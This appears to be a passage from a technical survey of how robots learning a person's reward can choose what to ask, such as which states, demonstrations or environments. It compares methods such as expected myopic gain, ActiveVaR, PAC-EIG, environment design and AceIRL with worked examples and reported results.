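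This calculation counts two policies as different however close they are, but the rule Lopes and colleagues published first sorts the probabilities into bins. With ten bins, the number Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments, both policies at s₁ fall into the same bin, so s₁ scores 0. The three policies at s₀ fall into different bins, so s₀ still scores 0.860. The published rule would therefore correctly ask at s₀. Separating the two policies at s₁ would take nearly 3,000 bins.

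The objection still holds, because other rewards make the binned rule fail too. If the better action at s₁ had a reward of 1.5 or 3 instead of 5 or 7, the teacher would take it with probability 0.73 or 0.98, which are in different bins.

| Measure | Altered s₁ | s₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Binned policy entropy | 1 bit | 0.860 bits |
| Expected information about the reward | 0.108 bits | 0.085 bits |
| Expected improvement in the robot's choice | 0 | 0.069 |

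Now even a robot that measured information about the reward correctly would ask at s₁, because the teacher's answer there gives more information about the reward. But the first action at s₁ is better whether its reward is 1.5 or 3, so the answer doesn't help the robot choose an action. At s₀, one answer raises the robot's average reward by 0.069, out of the 0.09 it could gain by learning the best action with certainty.

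This conflict does not arise with the original numbers. With rewards of 5 or 7, the teacher almost always gives the same answer at s₁, so the answer provides less than a thousandth of a bit of information about the reward. A robot would ask at s₀ whether its aim was to learn the reward or to act well. The published example therefore shows only that exact policy entropy is a poor guide to either aim.

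### Expected myopic gain

The most direct remedy is to estimate how much better the robot would act after each possible answer. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010), in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, apply the value of information to policies in this way. For a question q with answer o, the gain is

Gain(q, o) = E[V^new(s) | o] − E[V^old(s) | o],

where s is the robot's current state, V^new is the value of the best policy given the answer, and V^old is the value of the policy it would have followed otherwise. The expected myopic gain is the average over all the answers, weighted by their probabilities, and the robot sets it against the cost of asking, as with EVOI.

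Both policies must be valued under the beliefs the robot holds after the answer. Suppose the coffee robot thinks w = 0 and w = 2 are equally likely and is about to take the near route, which ties with the wide one at −3. With β = 1, if the teacher takes the wide route, the robot's average w rises to 1.46. The near route is then worth −3.46 and the wide route −3, so the robot gains 0.46 by switching. Comparing the robot's expected value before and after this answer would miss the gain, since both are −3. If the teacher takes the near route, the robot keeps its plan and gains nothing. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected myopic gain is 0.23.

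Cohn, Maxim and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if the robot can ask exactly one question and never changes its policy afterwards. They tested it in a grid of nine states, where the robot could ask for the reward of one state. A random question improved the robot's return by 0.85 on average, and the question with the largest expected gain improved it by 1.23. The best single question for all the sampled grids, chosen in hindsight, improved it by 1.34.

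Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011), in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*, extended the rule to questions about actions. For each state the robot might ask about and each action the teacher might answer with, it updates its beliefs, plans for the average reward and compares the new plan with the old one. Planning for every possible answer made this about 200 times slower per question than computing Lopes and colleagues' score.

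They compared the two rules in a version of the puddle world with 441 cells and 2,500 possible rewards. The simulated teacher made no mistakes, and the robot always started in the same corner. Expected myopic gain did best on the first question at every discount factor, as the theorem predicts. Over five questions, the comparison depended on how far ahead the robot had to look:

- With γ = 0.2, expected myopic gain did better throughout, and Lopes and colleagues' rule was about as good as asking at random. A reward two steps later counts for only 4% of its full value, so the robot needed to know only what to do near the start.
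- With γ = 0.9, expected myopic gain was better for the second to fourth questions.
- With γ = 0.99, the gap narrowed, and Lopes and colleagues' rule was better for the fourth and fifth questions.
- With γ = 0.999, expected myopic gain was better again. The robot would spend so long at the goal that a penalty on the way hardly mattered, and it used its questions to locate the goal instead of the puddle.

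The results for γ = 0.99 show the drawback of looking only one question ahead, since the questions chosen this way were worth less together than those chosen by a rule that ignored value.

Which method finds better questions also depends on computing time. In a driving simulation with 1,000 possible rewards, there were too many situations to consider them all, so each method chose from a random sample. With less than about three seconds, Lopes and colleagues' rule found better questions than expected myopic gain because it could examine many more candidates. With more time, expected myopic gain found better ones. A hybrid did at least as well as either method at every time limit. It used Lopes and colleagues' rule to rank 16 random situations, then calculated the expected myopic gain for as many of the top ones as time allowed.

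### Asking where the policy could fail badly

An average gain can hide a small chance of a serious mistake. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose questions by value at risk, a measure that banks use for potential losses. Their method, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Draw rewards from the posterior, and find the best policy for the most probable reward.
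2. For each state and each sampled reward, calculate how much this policy would lose compared with the best policy for that reward.
3. Sort the losses for each state and find the value that 95% of them do not exceed. This is the state's value at risk.
4. Ask for the teacher's action in the state with the highest value at risk, update the posterior and repeat.
5. Stop when the highest value at risk is below a threshold ε.

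The designer can use the threshold to set a meaningful stopping point, such as when the robot is 95% confident of losing less than 5% of the best policy's value. Chajewska and colleagues' system also stops when a loss is low enough, but it uses the average loss, which may stay low even if a few cases are very bad.

Value at risk ignores the size of losses beyond the chosen percentage. If that percentage is 5%, a state from which the policy has a 6% chance of losing 4 scores 4. A state with a 4% chance of losing 100 scores 0, although its average loss is nearly 17 times as large.

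Brown and colleagues illustrate ActiveVaR's advantage over Lopes and colleagues' rule in a grid of coloured cells whose rewards the robot does not know. Every route from the right-hand side crosses a blue cell, so learning how bad blue is cannot improve the robot's route from there. Both rules selected the same state on that side for the first question. Lopes and colleagues' rule then selected another state next to blue, while ActiveVaR selected one next to yellow.

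In 8 × 8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than Lopes and colleagues' rule or random questions. Its advantage over random questions depended on the layout. When the robot showed its own trajectories and asked which parts were good or bad, ActiveVaR was at first only slightly better than random questions. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the many features, which made almost any question informative. In a sparser grid, random questioning took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

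In the same test with trajectories, an earlier method that maximised information about the reward learned more from each question than ActiveVaR did. But it took 866 seconds to choose a trajectory, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. ActiveVaR was therefore more useful, since a person would not wait over 14 minutes for each question.

Brown and colleagues also taught a robot to set a table. The robot generated 50 arrangements of the objects, picked the one where its placement of a vase or spoon had the highest value at risk, and asked where the item should go. Over 100 trials, it made smaller errors than a robot that asked about random arrangements. The estimated bound also stayed above the worst error the researchers measured, and it tightened as the robot received more demonstrations. These demonstrations came from artificial rewards of the form the robot assumed, which is the easiest case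 for such a bound.

The high-risk state is not always the best place to ask. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, the robot passes two forks in a row. One branch of the first fork gives +2 and the other gives −2. Both lead to the second fork, where one branch gives +10 and the other gives −10. The robot does not know which branch is which at either fork.

With γ = 0.9, a robot that starts at the first fork and guesses wrong at both loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22, while one that starts at the second and guesses wrong loses 20. (Bajgar and colleagues give 11 and 10, half these amounts, because they measure loss against an average guess.) ActiveVaR therefore asks at the first fork, although most of the risk there comes from the second. If the robot is equally likely to start at either fork, its average loss is 10.5. A reliable answer at the first fork reduces this to 9.5, and one at the second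 reduces it to 1.

### Whole demonstrations and the jail

All these methods can ask for one action at a time, which works poorly for some tasks. Someone teaching a car would probably find it easier to drive for a minute in a simulator than to label hundreds of snapshots. In 2023, Kweon, Hwang and Park proposed a rule for choosing where to start such a demonstration. As Bajgar and colleagues describe it, the robot predicts the path the teacher would take from each possible start and adds up the entropy of the teacher's next action at every state along it.

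This is the rule that kept choosing the "jail" as the start in Bajgar and colleagues' grid. The teacher takes each of the five actions there with probability 0.2, so the entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the highest possible for five actions. The teacher can never leave, so every step adds 2.32 bits and no other start can score higher. The score also stays the same whatever the teacher answers.

The same thing can happen in less contrived cases. If three actions are tied for best and all the others are clearly bad, the teacher's action has an entropy of 1.58 bits. If one of two actions is best and the robot does not know which, the entropy is only 1 bit, so the robot would ask in the first state even though it has nothing to learn there.

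The error becomes clear if we split the entropy of the teacher's action A into two parts:

H(A) = I(A; r) + E[H(A | r)].

The first part is the information that the action gives about the reward r. The second is the randomness that would remain even if the robot knew the reward, and in the jail it accounts for all 2.32 bits. Reward-EIG, one of the two rules that Bajgar and colleagues propose, keeps only the first part. For a whole demonstration τ starting at s₀, it is

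Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀) = E[log p(τ | r, s₀) − log p(τ | s₀)].

To estimate it, the robot samples rewards from its posterior and simulates the demonstrations a teacher with each reward would give. A start scores highly if these demonstrations are much more probable under the reward that produced them than on average across the sampled rewards. Any demonstration from the jail has the same probability under every reward, so the jail scores zero.

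Asking for single actions can be a better use of the teacher's time than asking for whole demonstrations. In the 2024 experiments by Bajgar and colleagues, one demonstration taught the robot more than one action did. But demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and the same number of separately chosen actions taught it more. The better option depends on whether the teacher finds it easier to continue a demonstration or to answer questions about unconnected situations.

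### Asking about the robot's own mistakes

Reward-EIG can still waste questions if the aim is to act well. A robot that already knows to avoid lava may ask exactly how bad lava is. To prevent this, Bajgar and colleagues first define how good the robot's policy has to be. A policy is (ε, δ)-probably approximately correct (PAC) if the robot is at least 1 − δ sure that the policy's regret, the gap between its expected return and the best possible, is at most ε. For example, a (5, 0.1)-PAC policy has at most a 10% chance of a regret greater than 5. These probabilities come from the robot's posterior, so they are reliable only if its prior and its model of the teacher are sound.

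The robot could ask for the demonstration that would reduce its expected regret most, which is expected myopic gain applied to whole demonstrations. But it would have to update its beliefs and plan again for every demonstration the teacher might give. Cohn, Durfee and Singh could quickly update beliefs over a finite list of rewards, but a single update over continuous rewards took Bajgar and colleagues between 5 seconds and 5 minutes.

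Asking for whatever gives the most information about the policy's regret takes less computation, but it can fail. Suppose one action gives 0 and two others give +50 and −100, but the robot does not know which of those two is which. It chooses 0, since each of the others averages −25. It then knows that its regret is exactly 50, so no question can tell it more about its regret, even though a good teacher could show it how to gain 50.

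Bajgar and colleagues solve this by comparing the robot's choice with each alternative separately. For an alternative action a in state s, the immediate regret is

R(s, a) = max{0, Q∗(s, a) − Q∗(s, π(s))}.

In the example, this is 50 for one alternative and 0 for the other, and the robot does not know which, so there is something to ask about. Their main rule, PAC-EIG, sorts each immediate regret into one of three classes:

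- "correct" if the regret is 0;
- "approximately correct" if it is above 0 but below ε(1 − γ);
- "not correct" if it is at least ε(1 − γ).

The factor 1 − γ allows for repeated mistakes. A policy that loses up to ε(1 − γ) at every step loses at most ε in total, because the discount weights sum to 1/(1 − γ). PAC-EIG then chooses the start whose demonstration is expected to give the most information about the classes of all state-action pairs.

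In the altered version of the two-state example, PAC-EIG gives s₁ a score of zero because the robot's action there is "correct" under both rewards, so the robot asks at s₀. In the example with two forks, the robot asks at the second fork if ε is large enough that only the ±10 matters. If ε is small, it has to settle both forks and can ask about either first.

### Why the questions must eventually succeed

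Bajgar and colleagues' bound on the expected number of demonstrations applies to PAC-EIG. The proof is for a robot that always takes the action most likely to be optimal.

First, suppose no policy is (ε, δ)-correct yet. Whenever the robot's policy has total regret of at least ε, it loses at least ε(1 − γ) in some state. This happens with probability more than δ, and there are |S| states, so in at least one state the probability of such a loss is at least δ/|S|.

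Secondly, the robot's action in that state also has a reasonable chance of being the best. It was the most likely of |A| actions, so its probability is at least 1/|A|. The two possibilities predict different behaviour. If the robot's action is best, the teacher takes it at least as often as any other. If some alternative is better by ε(1 − γ), the teacher takes that alternative at least exp(β(1 − γ)ε) times as often. An answer therefore gives at least this much information on average:

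g = δ(1 − e^(−β(1−γ)ε))² / (4|A|²(|A| − 1)³|S|).

Third, the robot starts with finite uncertainty. Across all possible policies, there are |S||A|(|A| − 1) comparisons between two actions, each with three possible classes, so the total entropy is at most h = |S||A|(|A| − 1) ln 3. If every demonstration removes at least g of this entropy, the robot needs at most h/g demonstrations in expectation.

This bound is extremely loose. One of Bajgar and colleagues' experiments used an 8 × 8 grid with five actions, β = 2 and ε(1 − γ) = 0.01. With δ = 0.1, the uncertainty h is about 1,400 and the guaranteed gain g is about 10⁻¹⁰, so the bound is about 15 trillion demonstrations, while the experiment ran for 150. Accepting a larger ε lowers the bound, but never below 5.8 billion for this grid. Even with two states, two actions and ε(1 − γ) = 1, the bound is about 1,900.

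The proof is so pessimistic because it assumes that every demonstration is as uninformative as possible and that what the robot learns in one state gives it no information about any other. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. In practice, the bound means that a robot using PAC-EIG cannot get stuck as it does with action entropy, because there is always a useful question to ask until its policy is good enough. Villin and colleagues prove similar progress for a learner that chooses the environment. The information left for that learner to gain falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

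### What happened in the grid worlds

Bajgar and colleagues tested the rules in three kinds of grid, with 16 random instances of each. In the 6 × 6 grid with the jail, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG both learned an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 instances. The robot had only three unknown rewards there, and knowing them was nearly the same as knowing how to act.

In a 10 × 10 grid where every cell had its own random reward, the robot could act well without knowing all the rewards. It could start in only two places, so much of the grid was irrelevant to any sensible route. The researchers used a version of PAC-EIG here that multiplies each immediate regret by how often the robot's policy visits the state, with later visits discounted. Regan and Boutilier's strategy for asking about rewards uses the same kind of weighting. By step 50, the weighted version had reached zero regret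 and a (0.1, 0.1)-correct policy, while Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR had higher regret.

Unweighted PAC-EIG did only about as well as Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR, so the improvement came from knowing where the robot would go. Asking about mistakes instead of rewards was not enough by itself.

In an 8 × 8 grid where the robot could start anywhere, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG performed about equally well at both learning the reward and reducing regret. ActiveVaR roughly matched them, despite the example with the two forks, and Bajgar and colleagues call it a strong option. Lopes and colleagues' rule did worse. Action entropy stopped making much progress after about 50 questions, when most of the remaining unpredictability came from choices between nearly equally good actions.

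A designer gains most from choosing questions that target behaviour when much of what the robot could learn will never affect its route. If every state matters, learning the reward is a good substitute. The evidence comes from small grids and simulated teachers who followed the Boltzmann model with a β that the robot knew. In the two random grids, the rewards were drawn from the robot's own prior. The comparison left out expected myopic gain, so it does not show how much PAC-EIG loses by measuring information about mistakes instead of the improvement itself.

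### Asking in the middle of a task

In the methods described so far, the robot learns first and acts afterwards. In an assistance game, a person and a robot act in the same environment and share a reward, but only the person knows the preferences that determine it. If the robot can ask questions, each question is an action that takes time the robot could spend on the task. *AssistanceZero* (2025) contrasts assistance games with the usual training of chatbots, which rewards single replies that people rate highly and so discourages chatbots from asking for clarification.

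A robot that can ask at any time has a reason to put questions off. Suppose the coffee robot may later have to choose between two cupboards for the clean cups, but there is a 50% chance that the user will put them away first. Each question carries a penalty of 0.2, whenever the robot asks it. Asking now incurs the full 0.2, whereas waiting until the choice arises incurs 0.1 on average and leads to the same decision. The user may also open one of the cupboards in the meantime and reveal the answer without being asked. The robot therefore does better to ask only about the doorway it is approaching. It may act correctly all day and still know very little about the user's preferences at the end.

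Waiting to ask is a mistake if the answer will then come too late. In *Planning Delayed-Response Queries and Transient Policies under Reward Uncertainty*, Cohn, Durfee and Singh consider an agent that has to keep acting until the person replies. It needs to choose its question and its interim behaviour together, because the best place to wait may depend on what it asked. For instance, the coffee robot might ask about the doorway early and walk towards a point from which both routes are still open.

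Such planning takes a lot of computation because the robot has to consider what the person might do, what it would infer and what it could ask next. If the robot and the person each have five actions, there are 25 combinations at every step and about 95 trillion sequences over ten steps. *Scalably Solving Assistance Games*, by Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, identifies intractable planning and the need for an accurate model of the user as obstacles to solving larger problems.

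*AssistanceZero* makes the planning manageable with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates only a small part of the possible future. At each point, the search favours actions that look valuable or that it has rarely tried. Each simulation adds one new situation to the tree. A neural network estimates that situation's value, and the search uses the estimate to revise the values of the actions that led to it. The robot can then choose a question in reasonable time, but it is not guaranteed to find the best one.

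The model of the user is harder to simplify. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what the robot learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy. For example, someone who moves their chair away from the doorway may want more room, but the move is evidence of this only if a person who did not mind would have stayed put. People may also change how they act once they know the robot is learning from them, which changes what their actions mean.

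*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. The paper measures how far the total reward earned by the person and the assistant falls short of what the best joint policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. The person's preferences may change from round to round. But each round consists of one action by the person and one response by the assistant, so the guarantee does not cover a long task in which the robot must decide when to interrupt.

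## What demonstrations in one environment cannot reveal

However well a robot chooses its questions, it learns only how the teacher acts in the environment where it asks them. Even if the robot knew how likely the teacher was to take each action in every state of a kitchen, many reward functions would fit those probabilities perfectly, and some of them would call for different behaviour once the furniture moved. To rule out the wrong ones, the robot has to see the teacher act under other conditions.

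### Different rewards, same policy

If a task always lasts equally long, adding the same number to the reward in every state doesn't affect behaviour, because it changes the value of every policy by the same amount. Demonstrations therefore can't reveal this number, but that is harmless because it makes no difference in any other environment either. Demonstrations also can't reveal the reward in a state that nobody can reach, which can matter if the environment changes. If a kitchen has a locked pantry, the teacher acts the same whether they would love or hate to have the robot in there, so the robot won't know whether to go in if someone unlocks the door.

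Potential shaping is a less obvious change that also preserves the policy. Pick any number Φ(s) for each state, and add

Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

to the reward for taking action a in state s, where s′ is the next state. Along any path, the Φ of each new state cancels against the amount subtracted one step earlier. Only Φ(s₀), the number for the starting state, is left, and it is the same for every policy.

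*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes how far a complete policy determines the reward under entropy regularisation, where the teacher maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. This teacher follows a form of the Boltzmann model, so the probabilities of their actions show how much better one action is than another. The complete policy therefore determines the reward except for potential shaping. With 20 states and five actions, for example, there are 100 reward values but only 80 independent action probabilities, so 20 numbers remain undetermined, one Φ for each state. A teacher who never errs reveals less, because they show only which action is best.

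Suppose the coffee robot is in a doorway. It can go left to the table or right to the counter, and then it stays there for good. The table below compares two possible rewards, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step in the doorway | 0 | 2 |
| Reward per step at the table | 1 | 1 |
| Reward per step at the counter | 0 | 0 |
| Original kitchen: value of going left | 9 | 11 |
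| Original kitchen: value of going right | 0 | 2 |
| Counter blocked: value of going left | 9 | 11 |
| Counter blocked: value of always trying to go right | 0 | 20 |

In the original kitchen, going left is better by 9 under both A and B, so for any β, a Boltzmann-rational teacher goes left equally often under either reward. Even choosing starting states carefully, as PAC-EIG does, cannot separate A from B there. But if a chair blocks the way to the counter, a robot that tries to go right stays in the doorway. It should then still go to the table under A, but stay in the doorway under B.

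The extra 2 in the doorway is potential shaping in the original kitchen, with Φ = 2 in the doorway and 0 elsewhere. Once the robot can stay in the doorway, shaping with the same Φ would add only 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2 per step there, so a bonus of 2 is no longer shaping. So whether two rewards look alike depends on the transition probabilities, or dynamics. A teacher who acts with the counter blocked would show the robot whether A or B is right.

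### If the learner could set any task

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a learner that faces many tasks for the same person. The reward in each task is the sum of a known, task-specific part R and an unknown part θ that reflects the person's lasting preferences. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers courtesies such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. The paper proves that two versions of θ give the same optimal policies in all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant. A learner that can choose its tasks can therefore learn everything about θ that affects behaviour.

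In their construction, one reference state has a reward of 0. From every other state, the teacher can stay for good or move to the reference state. The teacher stays if θ(s) + R(s) is positive, so if the learner sets R(s) to −0.5 and the teacher stays, θ(s) is at least 0.5. By adjusting R(s) after each task, the learner can run a binary search on all the states at once. If every θ(s) is between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find them all to within 0.01, however many states there are.

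Seven demonstrations is a small number only because each one shows what the teacher would do from every state. With 1,000 states, each demonstration amounts to 999 error-free answers. The learner must also be able to create any task.

When the learner cannot choose the tasks, Amin and colleagues count its mistakes instead. The learner keeps an ellipsoid of possible values of θ and acts on the value at its centre. If the resulting policy loses more than ε, the teacher demonstrates the right policy, and the learner discards the half of the ellipsoid that is inconsistent with the demonstration. With d unknown values, the learner makes at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε) mistakes, or about 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1. In the worst case, the number of mistakes any algorithm makes grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

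This learner may never find θ. If the same task keeps coming up, it can act perfectly after one demonstration, and it learns nothing more about the person.

### When two environments are enough

If a robot knows the teacher's policies completely, two environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment has its own set of shaping terms, and the two sets must share only constants. But even when the environments meet this condition, a robot that sees only a limited number of demonstrations can get the reward badly wrong.

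Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show this with two states, where the teacher wants to be in state 1. Actions have no effect on where the teacher ends up in one environment, and in the other only a single action in state 0 has a very slight effect. The condition holds, but the opposite of the true reward explains both sets of demonstrations almost as well as the true reward does. A robot that learned this opposite reward would avoid state 1 in a new environment where its actions had a large effect on where it ended up.

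They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with principal angles, which measure how much the two sets of shaping terms differ in direction. The smallest angle is always zero because both sets include the constants. If the second-smallest angle is large enough, a reward that fits both environments well will work under any dynamics. If even the largest angle is small, the environments are so alike that a reward learned in one will work in the other.

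### Choosing the environment with the most regret

A designer usually has a limited choice of environments, such as a few ways to rearrange the furniture. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by regret. For each environment, the robot finds the policy with the lowest average regret over its posterior beliefs, and it asks for a demonstration in the environment where this regret is highest.

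If the robot thinks rewards A and B are equally likely, its regret in the original kitchen is zero, because going left is optimal under both. With the counter blocked, it loses 9 if it goes left and B is true, or if it stays and A is true. Either choice has an average regret of 4.5, so the robot asks the teacher for a demonstration with the counter blocked. If the highest regret across the available environments were zero, maximizing the average reward under the posterior would already give an optimal policy in each of them.

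Kleine Buening and colleagues first tried this rule in a maze with three goals and some lava. The simulated teacher always went to the nearest goal, so in a fixed maze the learner never saw the other two. When the learner could move obstacles between rounds, it blocked the goals it knew about. After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. Three random mazes did not reveal all the goals.

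They also tested a version for continuous movement, which uses several separate reward estimates instead of a posterior. The learner received 50 demonstrations and then trained new policies in ten environments it had not seen. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the teacher scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
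| Maze | 71 | 53 | 52 | 22 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 | −6 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 | −14 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 | 130 |

Choosing the environments helped in the maze and Swimmer tasks. In the other two, the learner gained from seeing several environments but not from choosing them. Copying worked best for Swimmer because the copied movements still worked when the researchers changed gravity and the swimmer's body, so the learner did not need to learn a reward.

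### Curvature as a measure of information

The regret rule has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs. Villin and colleagues obtain one by measuring how strongly the teacher's behaviour would respond to a change in the reward. They call the unknown feature weights θ and assume an entropy-regularised teacher. The optimal value in an environment P, including the bonus for unpredictability, is then a smooth function of the weights, V∗_P(θ). Its slope gives the total features that the teacher collects on average. Its curvature,

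F_P(θ) = ∇²V∗_P(θ),

shows how quickly those totals change as the weights change.

Suppose a teacher chooses between two actions whose values differ by x, and takes the first with probability p. The curvature with respect to x is βp(1 − p). With β = 1, this is 0.25 if the teacher is equally likely to take either action, and about 0.01 if they take the first 99% of the time. A small change in the reward therefore noticeably changes the behaviour of a teacher who is close to indifferent, but barely changes that of one who is nearly certain. If a change in the reward does not affect x, the curvature in that direction is zero.

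In the doorway example, the curvature for the doorway's reward is zero in the original kitchen and positive when the counter is blocked. Directions of zero curvature are changes to the reward that demonstrations in that environment cannot reveal, such as potential shaping and changes to rewards in unreachable states. The remaining directions form the environment's identifiable subspace. This subspace doesn't depend on the true weights, so the learner can work it out before seeing any demonstrations. Together, the subspaces of all the available environments span everything the learner could find out, and d_U is the dimension of that span.

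Let F be the sum of the curvatures from all the demonstrations so far. The learner scores each environment by

g(P) = max_v (vᵀF_P v)/(vᵀF v),

where v ranges over the directions in the combined space. This is the most that one demonstration in P could add in any direction, relative to what the learner already knows there. Suppose the learner has 100 units of information about one weight and 4 about another. A demonstration that adds 10 units about the first weight scores 0.1, while one that adds 1 unit about the first and 2 about the second scores 0.5. The learner prefers the second demonstration, although it provides fewer units in total.

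The score g(P) also limits the robot's loss. Once the estimate of the weights is accurate enough, the loss in environment P is at most about g(P) times a factor that is the same for every environment. The robot therefore has the weakest guarantee in the environment from which it has the most left to learn.

Both F and F_P depend on the true weights, so the learner has to calculate them from its own estimate, which may be far off at the start. The method therefore has two phases:

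1. In a warm-up phase, ask for demonstrations in each environment in turn (round-robin).
2. Estimate the weights from all the demonstrations so far.
3. Calculate g for every environment at the estimated weights.
4. Ask for a demonstration in the environment with the highest g, and return to step 2.

### Why the number of environments drops out

When the learner chooses an environment with a high g, its information in some direction grows by a large proportion. This cannot happen many times, because there are only d_U dimensions and each further increase of the same proportion takes more information than the last. After the warm-up, the highest g falls roughly in proportion to d_U/n, where n is the number of rounds. The bound on the worst loss over all the available environments also falls as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so doubling the number of demonstrations roughly halves it.

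The number of available environments does not affect this rate. With round-robin selection, the corresponding bound is proportional to the number of environments instead of d_U, because the learner keeps returning to environments from which it can learn nothing new. With 1,000 environments and 20 dimensions, the round-robin bound is about 50 times as large. But the number of environments affects the length of the warm-up, since the learner must go through each one at least once.

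In an environment outside the available set, the robot may also suffer a loss that no number of demonstrations can remove. This happens if behaviour there depends on something that none of the available environments reveals. If nobody can block the counter during training, for instance, the robot will never learn whether A or B is right.

### Ten random environments and a hundred mazes

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on random MDPs with 20 states and five actions. The learner could choose among ten sets of dynamics and saw one demonstration per round, for 100 rounds. The researchers used principal angles to build four kinds of set:

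- **Equivalent.** All ten environments reveal the same things about the reward. Choosing among them brought no benefit, and copying the teacher worked about as well as learning a reward.
- **Similar.** A reward learned in one environment works well in the others. Methods that used a single environment began to fall behind.
- **Evenly diverse.** Rewards transfer equally poorly between any two environments. The active rule chose each environment about equally often, much like round-robin.
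- **Unevenly diverse.** Some environments have much in common and others are isolated. Active choice helped most here, and it concentrated on the most isolated environment and on those whose rewards transferred best to the rest.

The researchers then tested the learned rewards on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100, after training on the two diverse kinds of set.

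| Method | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues' rule | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying the teacher | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the evenly diverse sets, nearly all the benefit came from seeing several environments rather than from how the learner chose them. In the unevenly diverse sets, round-robin was barely better than copying, while active choice reduced the worst loss by more than a third.

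A second experiment used sets of 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid, with three goals of different value. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match the worst loss that round-robin reached with 100. Active choice with a warm-up took about 60 demonstrations to catch up with the version without one.

The active rule often chose mazes in which the teacher could not reach any goal. Such mazes do give information if the rest of the maze is open, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had said they give none. An entropy-regularised teacher who cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no reachable cell is better than another, because a teacher who liked a particular cell would have spent more time there. This does not apply to Bajgar and colleagues' jail, where the teacher had nowhere else to go.

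The proof covers only the version with a warm-up, but the version without one performed better. The required length of the warm-up depends on the true weights, so Villin and colleagues could not calculate it and used a third of the demonstrations. In the unevenly diverse sets, this made the worst loss on the training environments about 15% higher than with no warm-up, and using round-robin throughout made it about three times as high. They suggest that the active rule may cover the unexplored directions first even without a warm-up.

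The guarantee does not fully explain the savings either. Each state-action pair had its own reward weight, so there were 100 weights in the random MDPs and 245 in the mazes. The combined identifiable subspace therefore probably had more dimensions than there were environments, in which case the bound for active choice is no better than the bound for round-robin.

These tests used small environments in which the learner could list every state and knew the dynamics exactly. The teacher was a program whose β the learner knew. According to the analysis, assuming the wrong β adds a loss that grows with the square of the relative error. This covers a person who is more or less careful than expected, but not one who behaves differently in an unfamiliar kitchen because the layout confuses them. That person's preferences would seem to differ between kitchens, and the method would still fit a single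 reward to the behavior in both.

### When the learner does not know where its actions lead

All these methods assume that the learner knows the dynamics of every environment. Without that knowledge, even a correct answer can mislead it. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) gives the example of an agent choosing among four paths. A person may prefer the treasure at the end of one path but recommend the path to a carrot because the treasure is very hard to reach. An agent that does not know this would conclude that the person prefers carrots.

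The AceIRL algorithm learns the dynamics and the teacher's policy together. It cannot query any state it chooses, so it has to reach each one by taking actions from a fixed start. At each step it observes where its action led and what the teacher would have done. It uses no prior over rewards and aims to recover the feasible set, which contains every reward that would make the teacher's policy optimal.

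AceIRL calculates how far its estimate of the reward for each state-action pair could be from a feasible one:

C(s, a) = (steps left) × R_max × min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)).

R_max is the largest possible reward, n is the number of times the agent has tried the action there, and ℓ grows slowly with n. Once the uncertainty has begun to shrink, quadrupling n therefore roughly halves it.

The simple version, AceIRL Greedy, treats the uncertainty C as a reward and follows the path that collects the most of it. This can waste time in places that no sensible policy would visit. The full version keeps a confidence set of policies that could still be optimal and plans its exploration to reduce the uncertainty about those policies as much as possible. It also predicts how much each visit will reduce C, since a large uncertainty may be slow to shrink. The agent stops when the remaining uncertainty at the starting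 state is small enough to guarantee the accuracy ε the designer asked for.

Lindner and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of state-action pairs, 1/ε², and the fifth power of the episode length. The same bound applies to a learner that can sample any state directly and spreads its samples evenly. A second bound for the full version can be lower if the best action in each state is clearly better than the others.

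*Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports the average number of samples, over 50 runs, needed to bring regret below 40% of the difference between the best and worst policies.

| Environment | Random exploration | AceIRL Greedy | Full AceIRL | Even sampling of any state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Paths | 17,840 | 24,180 | 10,780 | 1,900 |
| Double Chain | 23,640 | 16,240 | 11,580 | 1,980 |
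| Chain | 161 | 153 | 142 | 78 |
| Random MDPs | 22 | 23 | 21 | 22 |
| Gridworld | 45 | 46 | 48 | 43 |

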